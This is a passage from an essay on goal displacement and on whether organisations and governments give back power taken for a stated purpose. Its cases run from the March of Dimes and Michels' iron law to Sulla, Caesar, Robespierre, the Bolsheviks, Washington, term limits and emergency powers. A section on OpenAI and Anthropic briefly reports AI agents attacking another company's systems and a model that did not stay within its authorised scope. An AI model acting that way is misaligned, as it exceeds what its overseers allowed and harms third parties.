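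However, the TVA may be a poor example of an organisation whose goals were displaced without anyone seeking power. SUNY Press's *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, treats conflict between rival groups and "ruthless domination" as central to how the agency developed. If this is right, some people at the TVA sought control and got it.

### The charity that achieved its goal

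Few organisations finish their work, so it is hard to observe what they do afterwards. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, came close to finishing. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and thousands of volunteers worked for it over the next two decades, according to Engage Journal's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. The foundation paid for the development of Jonas Salk's vaccine, and on 12 April 1955 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that the vaccine worked.

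Reporters asked him that day what the foundation would do next. According to an oral history at Columbia University, he called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said the foundation was considering moving into it. Three years later, Time's *Medicine* reported that he would soon announce a new programme whose plans had been "many years in the making". It covered arthritis and birth defects. A newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers says the foundation also promised to keep helping polio patients for as long as they needed care.

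The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers while its future was undecided, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. The foundation's next step is usually called goal succession, in which an organisation reaches one goal and adopts another. The foundation failed the simple test from the opening section, because its leaders kept it going after it had achieved its purpose. But its trained volunteers, contacts among medical researchers and proven way of raising money could serve other goals. If it had closed, someone who wanted to prevent birth defects might have had to spend years building these again.

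The order of the decisions is some evidence against this defence. O'Connor named mental health in 1955, but the foundation chose arthritis and birth defects in 1958, so its leaders seem to have decided that it should continue before they decided what it should do. That would be odd for a group founded only to end polio, but less odd for people who had a useful organisation and wanted to find the best use for it. Records of their discussions could help settle this, especially if they show whether anyone compared the new programme with closing the foundation and giving its money to existing charities.

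The foundation also changed its aims openly, which counts in its favour. It had to ask the public for donations again under the new aims, and people who cared only about polio could refuse.

The Townsend movement, a less flattering comparison, campaigned in the 1930s for generous old-age pensions in the United States and lost much of its support after Congress passed Social Security. Sheldon Messinger, who studied its decline in 1955, found that it had come to rely on selling products such as vitamins and holding social events. These activities kept the organisation going but did little for pensions. The polio foundation's new work helped patients who had no part in running it, which is a good reason to judge the two cases differently.

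### How iron is the law?

Michels claimed that organisation always leads to oligarchy, so one large and lasting democratic union would refute him. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman thought they had found one in the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. For *Union Democracy* (1956), they interviewed more than 400 of its members. The union had political factions that competed in real elections and were ready to expose each other's misconduct.

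They traced this partly to the union's origins in local unions that wanted to keep their independence. Its members also came from similar backgrounds. An officer who lost an election could go back to printing without a large drop in pay or status, so he had less to fear from losing than the German officials whose comfortable lives depended on their party. This suggests a practical remedy for one of the causes Michels identified, since leaders who can return to a decent job have less reason to confuse the organisation's survival with their own.

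Lipset and his colleagues chose the printers because they were unusual, and they largely agreed with Michels that organisations tend towards oligarchy. One exception would refute a law, but Michels may have claimed only a tendency. Drochon points out that in the German version of his famous sentence, Michels wrote that organisation means a "tendency" to oligarchy, but the English translation left that word out. Even a hostile article, Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties.

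In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill looked for this tendency in 683 wikis, websites whose users write and edit the pages together. As the wikis grew, small groups of early members tended to keep the positions of authority and use them to restrict contributions from other experienced members. These administrators were volunteers, so they cannot have been protecting their salaries. Studies of Wikipedia disagree. Piotr Konieczny studied the history of one of its policies and concluded in 2009 that the iron law had little effect there, but Bradi Heaberlin and Simon DeDeo found in 2016 that more than a decade of data on its norms fitted the law.

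Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman (2000) compared local unions in northern California to find out why a few had returned to recruiting workers and confronting employers, when most had settled into serving existing members. These few had gone through a political crisis that brought in new leaders, had staff who had been activists in other movements, and were under pressure from the national union to change. The central leadership thus helped to restore radicalism, which Michels would have expected it to suppress.

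In 2005, Darcy Leach reviewed almost a century of this research and found no consensus on whether the iron law holds or under what conditions. One difficulty is that Michels never defined oligarchy precisely. Another is that most of these studies measure who holds power, not what they use it for. A few leaders could hold office for life and still serve the founding purpose, and the members of a perfectly democratic union could vote to keep it going after it had nothing left to do.

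### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two companies that build the most capable AI systems were founded to make such systems safe or beneficial. Their critics think commercial competition has displaced that purpose. The companies answer that they can't influence how AI develops unless they build it themselves.

OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, described research for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its leaders soon concluded that they needed far more money for computing than donors would provide. In 2019 they created a company that could take investment under the non-profit's control, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California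 and Delaware. That October it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change removed the cap on returns and left the non-profit with about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its board.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed the purpose he gave money for. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. Such lawsuits depend on what the founders promised, to whom, and whether the plaintiff sued in time. A court can settle those questions without deciding whether the new company serves humanity better than the old non-profit would have. A more useful question, drawn from Selznick's account of the TVA, is whether investors who came in to keep the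 project alive now have enough influence to change its purpose.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, arguing that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models and that a careful company at the frontier can influence its rivals and governments. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, and would rely instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

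There is a serious argument for this change. If other developers carry on, a company that pauses alone may lose influence without making anyone safer. A promise that made sense when rivals seemed likely to copy it could do harm once it was clear that they would not.

The argument against the new condition is that promises like this are meant to hold when keeping them becomes difficult. The condition also depends on a company's lead over its competitors, not only on the danger. If three companies adopted it and none had a significant lead, it would not require any of them to pause, however weak their safeguards were, and each could truthfully say it kept going because of the other two.

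Influence is also an open-ended goal, because no amount of it guarantees that AI will be safe. The companies can therefore always give "we must stay at the frontier" as a reason to keep growing. As with the woman who saves so that she will never be poor, outsiders cannot tell from growth alone whether the companies want influence for safety or have come to want growth for its own sake.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct later in 2026 gives critics less support. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier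 training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The shelved release is probably the best evidence that safety can still override commercial interests at OpenAI, since a new model would have brought in customers. But a company that cared only about its own survival might have made the same decision, because another public failure could have brought lawsuits and regulation. The August pauses followed an attack that was already public, and two weeks is a short delay. Still, Anthropic's pause shows that the company will sometimes stop risky work even though its old promise no longer requires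 it to.

### Telling displacement from a sound change of plan

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This resembles the insurer's offer to the woman saving against poverty, because OpenAI would get the outcome it said it wanted without holding the power itself. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified, and a company that has come to value its own position can easily find a reason why none does. The promise would be a much better test of whether OpenAI wanted the outcome or the power if an outside body with access to the rival's work made that judgment.

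Reversals would also be informative. If Anthropic dropped its pledge only because rivals would not stop, it should restore the pledge once a law or an enforceable agreement made them stop. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to the outside evaluators. These positions fit a sincere belief that pausing alone is useless, but asking for coordination requires Anthropic to give up little until others agree. Accepting a binding limit that applied equally to everyone would require it to give up more, and would be stronger evidence if the limit also removed any lead Anthropic had at the time.

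Documents from before a decision are better evidence than explanations given afterwards. If Anthropic's leaders had recorded in 2023 what would make the pledge unwise, and those things then happened, the change would look like sound judgement. It would look more like displacement if the stated reasons kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. For any of these organisations, it would also help to know whether the leaders seriously considered merging, handing over their work or closing, and who argued for those options.

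People who share the original goal but no longer depend on the organisation can provide another check on its decisions. At an AI company these might be former employees who hold no shares, though people who leave are more likely to have disagreed with its leaders. It would be fairer to include people who left for unrelated reasons, and to ask them to judge a decision without knowing which company made it.

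## What happened when governments took extraordinary power for a stated good?

Governments that take extraordinary powers usually state a purpose and a limit for them, so historians can compare what leaders promised with what they did once they had the power. When leaders keep the power, there are four main explanations. They may have come to want it for itself, they may still need it against real enemies, they may fear what rivals would do to them if they stepped down, or people who never shared the purpose may have replaced them.

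### Rome from the early dictators to Caesar

Two consuls, elected by the citizens each year, normally governed the Roman Republic. If they couldn't handle a crisis, one of them could name a dictator, who outranked both until he had dealt with it. Romans used the office at least 85 times in three centuries, according to Fulcrum's *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, the publisher's page for a history by Mark Wilson. Some dictators fought wars, and others had small jobs, such as holding an election while the consuls were away.

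Ancient historians describe a six-month limit on Roman dictators' terms. Wilson doubts that this was a general rule, because some dictators served longer, and thinks they only had to resign once their task was done. BMCR's *Dictator* (2022), a review of his book, reports that in 66 known cases only one dictator tried to stay past his mandate. Wilson thinks this was because a dictator faced the whole community alone, without a loyal army, though the reviewer finds this debatable. Lucius Manlius, for example, became dictator in 363 BC only to hammer a nail into a temple wall as protection against a plague. He started raising troops for a war instead, had to resign, and was prosecuted the next year.

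The dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC, and generals with extended commands took over its military work. Some of their armies became more loyal to them than to the Senate. One of these generals, Lucius Cornelius Sulla, revived the office in 82 BC after winning a civil war. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, a history from the second century AD, Sulla proposed that Rome have a dictator for no fixed period, until the city, Italy and the government were on a firm foundation again, and he recommended himself. The old limit had depended on tasks that anyone could see were finished, such as driving a nail into a wall. It no longer held, because only Sulla could say when the government was firm enough.

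By Appian's count, Sulla killed or banished 90 senators and 2,600 knights, the wealthy class below the senators. Wilson points out that the purges mostly happened before Sulla became dictator, and that he used the dictatorship mainly for reform. He weakened the tribunes, who could veto laws on the people's behalf, and barred anyone from holding the same office twice within ten years. In 79 BC he gave up power, dismissed his bodyguard and offered to explain his actions to anyone who asked.

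Sulla passes the simple test from the opening section, since he stopped when he judged the work finished. He could also do so safely. Appian notes that 120,000 of his veterans were living in Italy on land and money he had given them, and that he had freed 10,000 of his enemies' slaves, who were ready to support him in the city. The safety of both groups depended on his. But Appian thinks Sulla left because he was tired of war and power and had come to love country life. His settlement did not last. The next consuls quarrelled almost at once, and within ten years the tribunes had their powers back.

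Julius Caesar's case is harder to judge. By 50 BC he had governed Gaul for most of a decade and wanted to be consul again. The people had voted to let him stand without coming to Rome, so he could go straight from one office to the next, but his opponents wanted to end his command first. He offered to give up eight legions and keep two, or even one, until he was elected. They refused, and in January 49 BC he led troops across the Rubicon, the boundary of his province, saying he was defending the tribunes who had used their vetoes for him.

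Suetonius, in *De Vita Caesarum, Divus Iulius*, a biography written about 160 years later, lists other motives that people suggested. Pompey, Caesar's rival, said Caesar couldn't afford the public works he had promised and so wanted turmoil. Others said Caesar feared a trial for breaking the law in his first consulship. Still others thought that habit had given him a love of power, and that he seized a chance to rule that he had wanted since youth. This last view mixes two of the histories in the opening section. Acquiring a love of power through habit would be conversion, but not if he had wanted to rule since youth.

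Caesar reportedly said over the dead at the battle of Pharsalus that his enemies would have convicted him if he had not turned to his army. Suetonius thought this made it more believable that Caesar had feared a trial, and many modern historians agree that he did. Morstein-Marx (2007), in *Caesar's Alleged Fear of Prosecution*, argues that they are wrong, because too many people, including Pompey, had benefited from the laws of Caesar's consulship to want them attacked in court, and a jury was unlikely to convict the popular conqueror of Gaul. Caesar also left the threat out of the surviving text of his own account of the war, where it would have helped his case. On this reading, his words at Pharsalus were an excuse for the deaths of so many citizens and are poor evidence of what he had feared. Morstein-Marx (2021), in *No Return*, concludes that Caesar wanted an honourable return within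 republican custom, and that the senator Cato and his allies forced the war.

Even if that is right about 49 BC, it doesn't explain what Caesar did after he won. He was dictator for eleven days in 49, received a ten-year term in 46, and became dictator "in perpetuity" early in 44, after he had beaten the last large army against him. His terms grew longer as his enemies grew weaker, which is the opposite of what we would expect if he needed power mainly to fight them. Suetonius reports a hostile writer's claim that Caesar said Sulla did not know his ABC when he resigned the dictatorship. Wilson, more cautiously, thinks "perpetual" meant that Caesar would keep his powers as long as he saw fit, and the reviewer adds that he might have resigned in favour of an heir. Senators murdered Caesar within weeks of his last appointment, before anyone could learn whether he would resign, and the republic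 he claimed to be defending did not recover.

### The Committee of Public Safety

In the spring of 1793 the new French republic was at war with much of Europe and faced a royalist revolt in the Vendée, in the west. On 6 April its elected assembly, the National Convention, created the Committee of Public Safety to organise the defence. The Committee's members had a one-month mandate that only the Convention could renew.

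The Convention renewed the Committee's powers every month for over a year, but it became less free to refuse. On 2 June an armed crowd surrounded the Convention and made it arrest the leaders of the Girondins, the more moderate republicans. Maximilien Robespierre, who joined the Committee in July, seems to have approved. Alpha History's *Robespierre advocates continued insurrection (1793)* prints private notes from that June, in which he wrote that if the deputies were merely sent home, "the republicans are lost". He expected the deputies to mislead the provinces and their replacements to be no better.

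The Convention had meanwhile written a democratic constitution, which voters approved that summer. In October it set the constitution aside and declared that the government would be revolutionary until the peace. A decree reproduced by Alpha History put the ministers under the Committee's authority and let the Committee recommend generals, but still required it to report to the Convention. The promised return to normal government no longer had a date, though people could at least observe whether peace had come.

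Robespierre defended the arrangement in a speech on 25 December. According to *Robespierre delivers an important report*, a summary by the American history centre CHNM, he described revolutionary government as a provisional form of war against the enemies of liberty, and said constitutional government would follow once liberty was secure. The army had just retaken the port of Toulon from the British, yet Robespierre opened the speech, *Rapport sur les principes du gouvernement révolutionnaire*, by urging the deputies on to new victories. He praised a maxim he attributed to Caesar, that nothing is done while anything remains to be done.

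By 5 February 1794, when Robespierre gave his speech *On Political Morality*, the French government had largely put down the revolts, and the danger of invasion had receded. He argued that the republic still needed both virtue, meaning devotion to republican ideals, and terror against those who lacked it, because secret enemies would go on undermining it after the open ones were beaten. This replaced a goal the government could reach with an open-ended one. The government could see when an invading army had left, but a month without visible plots couldn't prove that there were no traitors, since they might be hiding.

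In his speech *On the Principles of Political Morality*, Robespierre foresaw that the government might forget the people or fall into the hands of corrupt men. He relied on publicly stated principles to expose such a betrayal, which left open who would act on those principles if the government controlled the courts.

On 10 June the Convention passed a law that denied defence counsel to people tried before the Revolutionary Tribunal. French troops won a decisive victory at Fleurus on 26 June. Between the new law and the end of July, the tribunal in Paris sentenced nearly 1,400 people to death, more than in the previous fourteen months. On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were conspirators, but refused to name them. Deputies who thought he might mean them had him arrested the next day, and he was executed the day after. The Convention then required a quarter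 of the Committee to leave every month, and abolished it in 1795. The republic had survived its invaders, but the constitution of 1793 never took effect, and Napoleon seized power in 1799.

Need explains much of the Terror in 1793, when the republic might really have fallen, but much less of it by June 1794. The historians Albert Mathiez and Georges Lefebvre saw the Terror largely as a response to war and counter-revolution. François Furet argued that it came from the revolutionaries' own political ideas, and pointed out that it grew worse as the danger passed. His point is hard to answer for the law of 10 June, which made the emergency measures harsher. A normal delay in ending such measures would explain only why they continued after the threat had passed.

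Fear explains more than changes in the Committee's membership do, since nearly the same men served from September 1793 until Robespierre fell. Marisa Linton, in *Choosing Terror* (2013), argues that the revolutionary leaders were frightened of one another. They had seen the Girondins guillotined, then the radical Jacques Hébert, then Georges Danton, and a member who resigned could expect the same. The Committee's members had made losing power more dangerous for themselves by killing others who lost it.

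The evidence that Robespierre himself came to seek power for its own sake is mixed. In 1791 he gave up power on principle by persuading his fellow deputies to bar themselves from the next assembly. In the same month he argued for abolishing the death penalty, so he plainly changed his mind about methods later. But he stayed away from the Committee's meetings for several weeks before his fall, which would be odd if he had come to love the office. He may instead have come to believe that the republic could not be safe without him, a belief that would make a leader just as unwilling to give up power.

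### The Bolsheviks and the state that was to wither away

Vladimir Lenin wrote *State and Revolution* in 1917, while hiding from arrest. He argued that workers should take over state power, use it to suppress their former rulers, and let the state wither away once no classes were left to hold down. Until then, voters could recall any official at any time, and no official would earn more than a workman. He explicitly left open how long the withering would take.

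When Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, seized power in autumn 1917, they called their new government provisional until a Constituent Assembly, which voters across Russia were about to elect, could meet. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with wide peasant support, won about 40 per cent. The Assembly met in January 1918, and the Bolsheviks closed it after one session.

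Lenin justified closing the Constituent Assembly by arguing that the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their lists of candidates, so voters couldn't choose between the two wings. He also argued that the soviets, the elected workers' and soldiers' councils, were a higher form of democracy. The complaint about the lists had some merit, but Rosa Luxemburg, a revolutionary who supported much of what the Bolsheviks were doing, replied that the remedy for an outdated assembly was a new election. The civil war cannot fully explain the closure either, because the Bolsheviks acted before the worst of it, although there was already some fighting in the south.

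By March 1921 the Bolsheviks had beaten the main opposing armies, but they still faced famine, strikes and peasant revolts. At the start of that month, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled and demanded free elections to the soviets. A party faction called the Democratic Centralists had complained since 1919 that a few leaders were making all the decisions. The party's Tenth Congress opened on 8 March, during the revolt. It ordered all such factions to dissolve, and a secret clause let the Central Committee expel its own members by a two-thirds vote.

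Lenin presented the ban as a temporary measure for a dangerous moment. When a delegate proposed also barring rival platforms from future party elections, Lenin called the idea "excessive" and "impracticable". Karl Radek, another leading Bolshevik, said he would vote for the ban even though he could imagine it being used against people like himself. The resolution had no expiry date, and the party never lifted the ban. Joseph Stalin, who became general secretary in 1922, used it against his rivals, and by the end of 1927 the party had expelled Leon Trotsky, Radek and the rest of the organised opposition.

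Stalin continued to affirm the original purpose in speeches. In 1930 he told the party that it still stood for the withering away of the state, but that it first had to develop state power to its highest point. He admitted that this sounded contradictory. In 1939 he added that the state would have to remain even under communism while capitalist countries surrounded it, an argument a government can use for as long as it has foreign rivals.

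Replacement fits the 1930s well. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, said in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. By 1939, most of the people running the Soviet Union were not those who had made the revolution. But replacement cannot explain the closing of the Assembly or the ban on factions, because Lenin and his colleagues did both. By removing these limits, they left Stalin with fewer obstacles.

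The Bolsheviks had good reason to fear defeat, since both sides in the civil war shot prisoners. But the rebels they fought at Kronstadt wanted something close to what *State and Revolution* had promised. It is hard to argue that the Bolsheviks still needed power for their original goal when they used it against that demand, unless they were right that free elections would have let their enemies back in.

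Whether Lenin changed depends on what he wanted in 1917. Richard Pipes thought the Bolsheviks meant to rule alone from the start, in which case there was no idealism for power to corrupt. Alexander Rabinowitch, who studied their first year in Petrograd, put much more weight on how they improvised from crisis to crisis. Stephen Cohen argued that Stalin's rule was a break with the earlier party, not its natural result. In his last notes, from the winter of 1922 to 1923, Lenin attacked the growing bureaucracy and recommended removing Stalin as general secretary. The notes show he was still judging power by its results, but he did not propose letting other parties compete for it.

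### Washington gives it back

The American Congress appointed George Washington to command its army in June 1775. In December 1776, with the British army close to Philadelphia, Congress gave him powers resembling a Roman dictator's, for the same six-month term. He could raise new regiments, dismiss officers, take supplies and arrest people who refused to accept paper money from the army. Washington replied that the sword was the last resort for preserving liberty and should be the first thing laid aside once liberty was secure. Congress granted similar powers the next year, again for fixed periods.

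The limit might have failed in March 1783. The war was nearly over, Congress had not paid the army, and an anonymous letter at the camp in Newburgh, New York, urged the officers to refuse to disband if Congress did not meet their demands. Washington called a meeting and talked them out of it. The last British troops left New York in November, and on 23 December Washington returned his commission to Congress and went home to Virginia.

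Washington took power again as the first president in 1789. The new constitution did not limit how often a president could be re-elected. He wanted to leave after one term, but Thomas Jefferson and Alexander Hamilton, who agreed on little else, urged him to stay. He left after his second term, in March 1797, and an elected successor took office. The country kept its independence and its elected government, although its liberty did not extend to enslaved people, including those who worked Washington's estate.

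The four explanations for why people keep power can also help explain why Washington gave it up. The British had gone, so he no longer needed an army against them. He had a large estate to go back to, and nobody was likely to kill or prosecute him, whereas a French leader who stepped down in 1794 might have been executed. Taking over the government in 1783 would also have meant taking on the debts of a nearly bankrupt Congress and an unpaid army that wanted to go home. These circumstances made resigning easier, but other victorious generals have kept power with worse prospects, so his own wishes must have mattered.

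Historians disagree about what those wishes were. Garry Wills, in *Cincinnatus* (1984), argues that Washington understood how much authority a man could gain by giving power up. John Ferling, in *The Ascent of George Washington* (2009), portrays an ambitious and skilful politician. Washington's resignation in 1783 helped make him president, so giving power back once does not prove that someone doesn't want it. His retirement in 1797 is better evidence, because there was no higher office to gain. But he was 65 and tired of newspaper attacks, and may simply have had enough, as Appian thought Sulla had.

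Whatever Washington's character, his first limit also differed from the others because anyone could see whether the British army had left New York. Sulla, Robespierre and Stalin each set a condition that they could keep declaring unmet, and only Sulla ever said he had met his.

### The cases people remember

We can't tell from these histories how often power becomes an end in itself. Historians write about Caesar because he kept power and about Washington because he publicly gave it up, and people choose their examples from what historians have written.

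Suppose a hundred governments take emergency powers. Ninety give them back and ten keep them. All ten that keep them are well known, but only two of the others give them back dramatically enough to become famous. Someone who studied only the famous cases would find that ten out of twelve governments, or 83 per cent, kept their powers, when the true figure was 10 per cent. Famous cases could also understate the figure if governments that quietly kept a few emergency powers attracted less notice than those that gave everything back.

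Sulla and Caesar are the best-known Roman dictators, but most of the others carried out a specific task, such as holding an election, fighting a campaign or hammering in a ritual nail, and then gave up the office. The record is uncertain for the earliest dictators, because the Romans who wrote about them lived long after the events and may have wanted examples of men who gave up power willingly.

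## How often is extraordinary power given back, and what makes the difference?

Presidential term limits allow a fairer count than famous rulers do, because a president's last permitted term ends on a known date whether or not he is remembered. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers nearly every country that had such a limit after 2000. Up to August 2018, it records 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when a president reached the end of his last permitted term. It also records 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded.

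On these figures, one occasion in four led to an attempt, and one in six led to a successful attempt. Versteeg and her colleagues put the share who tried at about a third, presumably because they left some occasions out of that calculation. They put it at about half outside the strongest democracies.

A formal step, such as a court case or a proposed amendment, counted as an attempt to stay in office. Informal efforts also counted if the president took concrete steps and the proposal caused serious unrest. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay but did nothing because he knew he would fail, so he does not count as having tried. Leaving on time therefore doesn't show that a president had stopped wanting power. Trying to stay doesn't show that he wanted it for itself either, since he may have wanted more time to govern well. In South Korea, many people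 agree that the single five-year term is too short for that.

None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution, and in 46 of them the leader had first won power in a democratic election.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 100% |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
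| Install a successor whom the old president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

### What happens after an emergency

Emergency powers are closer to the Roman dictatorship, since a government takes them for a stated purpose and should return them afterwards. About nine in ten national constitutions now provide for them. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied how governments have used them since the 1980s. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, their paper with Khesali, examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's later book, *State of Emergency*, an emergency was unlawful if the government broke the rules for declaring it, went beyond the powers it allowed, or kept it going past the constitution's maximum term.

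That leaves 87 per cent within the law, but a lawful emergency can last for decades, as Egypt's did from 1981 to 2012. A better measure of whether governments return power is how soon civil liberties and institutions recover. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, followed 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency, and some countries may never have recovered.

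Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) looked for lasting damage in sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016, and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. The first version of the paper put the figure at 59 per cent, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis. The measure of erosion came from the V-Dem Institute, which combines the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. Their 2019 Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, reports 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown by this measure.

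Democratic erosion can be 75 per cent more likely in an emergency year and still be rare. If 2 democracies in 100 began to erode in a normal year, 3.5 in 100 would in an emergency year.

In the United States, emergencies tend to last because renewing them is easy. Around fifty national emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis. Every president since has renewed it, even though the American hostages came home in January 1981. Most of the fifty impose sanctions on foreigners, so presidents have less extra power over Americans than one might assume from the number.

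### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely* summarises his reasoning that governments get used to their new authority and the larger role becomes normal. Its American example is the emergency Harry Truman declared in 1950 over Korea. Later presidents used it to help justify sending troops to Vietnam, and it ended only after Congress reformed emergency law in 1976.

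American government spending fits the ratchet less well than one might expect. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of the economy in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 12 per cent by 1948. Higgs could reply that spending figures leave out much of the power a government keeps. In 1943, for example, Congress required employers to deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still have to do so.

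A government that stays larger after a crisis might also have grown without one. Suppose it employs 100,000 people and adds 2,000 a year. A crisis pushes the number to 200,000, but five years after the crisis began it is down to 110,000. That is more than before the crisis, but exactly what the earlier growth would have produced anyway. Testing for a ratchet therefore requires comparing the government with its earlier trend, and people can disagree about what that trend was. Even growth beyond the trend might be reasonable, for example if a country realizes after a flood that it needs a permanent flood agency.

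Bjørnskov and Voigt's work on recovery supports a weaker version of Higgs's ratchet idea. Many governments return to where they were, so the ratchet doesn't always hold, but they return more slowly when there was more power to gain.

### Pandemic powers

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over Covid-19. Since the virus reached nearly every country within a few months, researchers could compare how governments responded to much the same threat. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found that the political advantages of an emergency better explained which governments declared one than the state of public health did. They also concluded that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

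Some governments got similar powers without declaring an emergency, so a count of formal emergencies leaves them out. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a wider pattern of "undeclared rule by executive decree" in India under Narendra Modi.

The evidence on whether governments gave these powers back is thinner. Liberties, a European campaign group, reported in 2022 that many of its member organisations said their governments had kept pandemic powers after the crisis. Such groups look for abuses, so their reports are better at finding bad cases than at showing how common they are. The clearest case is Hungary, where the government let the pandemic emergency end in 2022 and declared a new one, citing the war in neighbouring Ukraine, which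 let it keep ruling by decree. South Africa's restrictions, by contrast, gradually ended. *Public health and democratic governance* notes that the country's score from Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, was 79 out of 100 in 2021, the same as before the pandemic.

Before the pandemic, autocracies were more likely than democracies to declare unlawful emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that democracies were more likely to do so during the pandemic, and that countries with better rule of law had a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. One possible reason is that an autocrat whose constitution allows almost anything has few rules to break. If so, the number of unlawful emergencies partly reflects how strict the rules are.

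### Do emergencies cause the damage?

Emergencies tend to happen in countries that are already in trouble, and that alone could make emergencies look harmful. Suppose we observe 1,000 country-years, 200 troubled and 800 calm. Democracy erodes in 10 per cent of the troubled years and 2 per cent of the calm ones, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Governments declare emergencies in 100 of the troubled years and 100 of the calm ones.

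| | Troubled years | Calm years | Cases of erosion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 100 | 100 | 12 | 6% |
| No emergency | 100 | 700 | 24 | 3% |

Erosion is twice as common under an emergency, but the emergency may not be the cause. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality, which rules out some other explanations. They couldn't adjust for things nobody measured, such as a president who was already planning to rule alone and declared an emergency to help him do it. They were cautious about causation themselves. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first version of their paper, compares an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse.

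The same difficulty affects research on terrorism. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries and found that governments became substantially more repressive after declaring an emergency, and that countries under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. The emergency may have provoked those attacks, or the government may have declared it because it rightly expected more. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively puts less weight on emergency powers than on two other ways terrorism can harm democracy: the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics.

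Earthquakes and floods make a better test because governments don't cause them. Using data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared deaths from natural disasters under different emergency constitutions, allowing for how many people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more power, even though the extra powers were supposed to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. In 1930, for example, a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic shortly after Rafael Trujillo took office. He used it to impose martial law and emergency taxes, and his dictatorship lasted for decades.

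Countries don't adopt their constitutions at random, though the disasters may be close to random. Countries that give their leaders sweeping emergency powers may also have worse building codes and hospitals, which would raise the death toll whatever the leaders wanted. A government can also use its extra powers badly in a flood without wanting those powers for their own sake. The result is therefore good evidence that emergency powers often fail to serve their purpose, but weaker evidence that leaders' desire for power is the reason.

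### Fixed terms, expiry dates and who has to act

Institutions can make leaders return power whatever their motives. Fixed terms have a fairly good record. Versteeg and her colleagues found that presidents or their allies got round the limit on only about 17 per cent of the occasions they counted. They think it helps that anyone can count a president's terms. A ruler can more easily dispute whether free speech is protected than whether a term has ended. Countries that adopt and keep term limits may also differ from others in other ways, so the limits may not fully explain this record.

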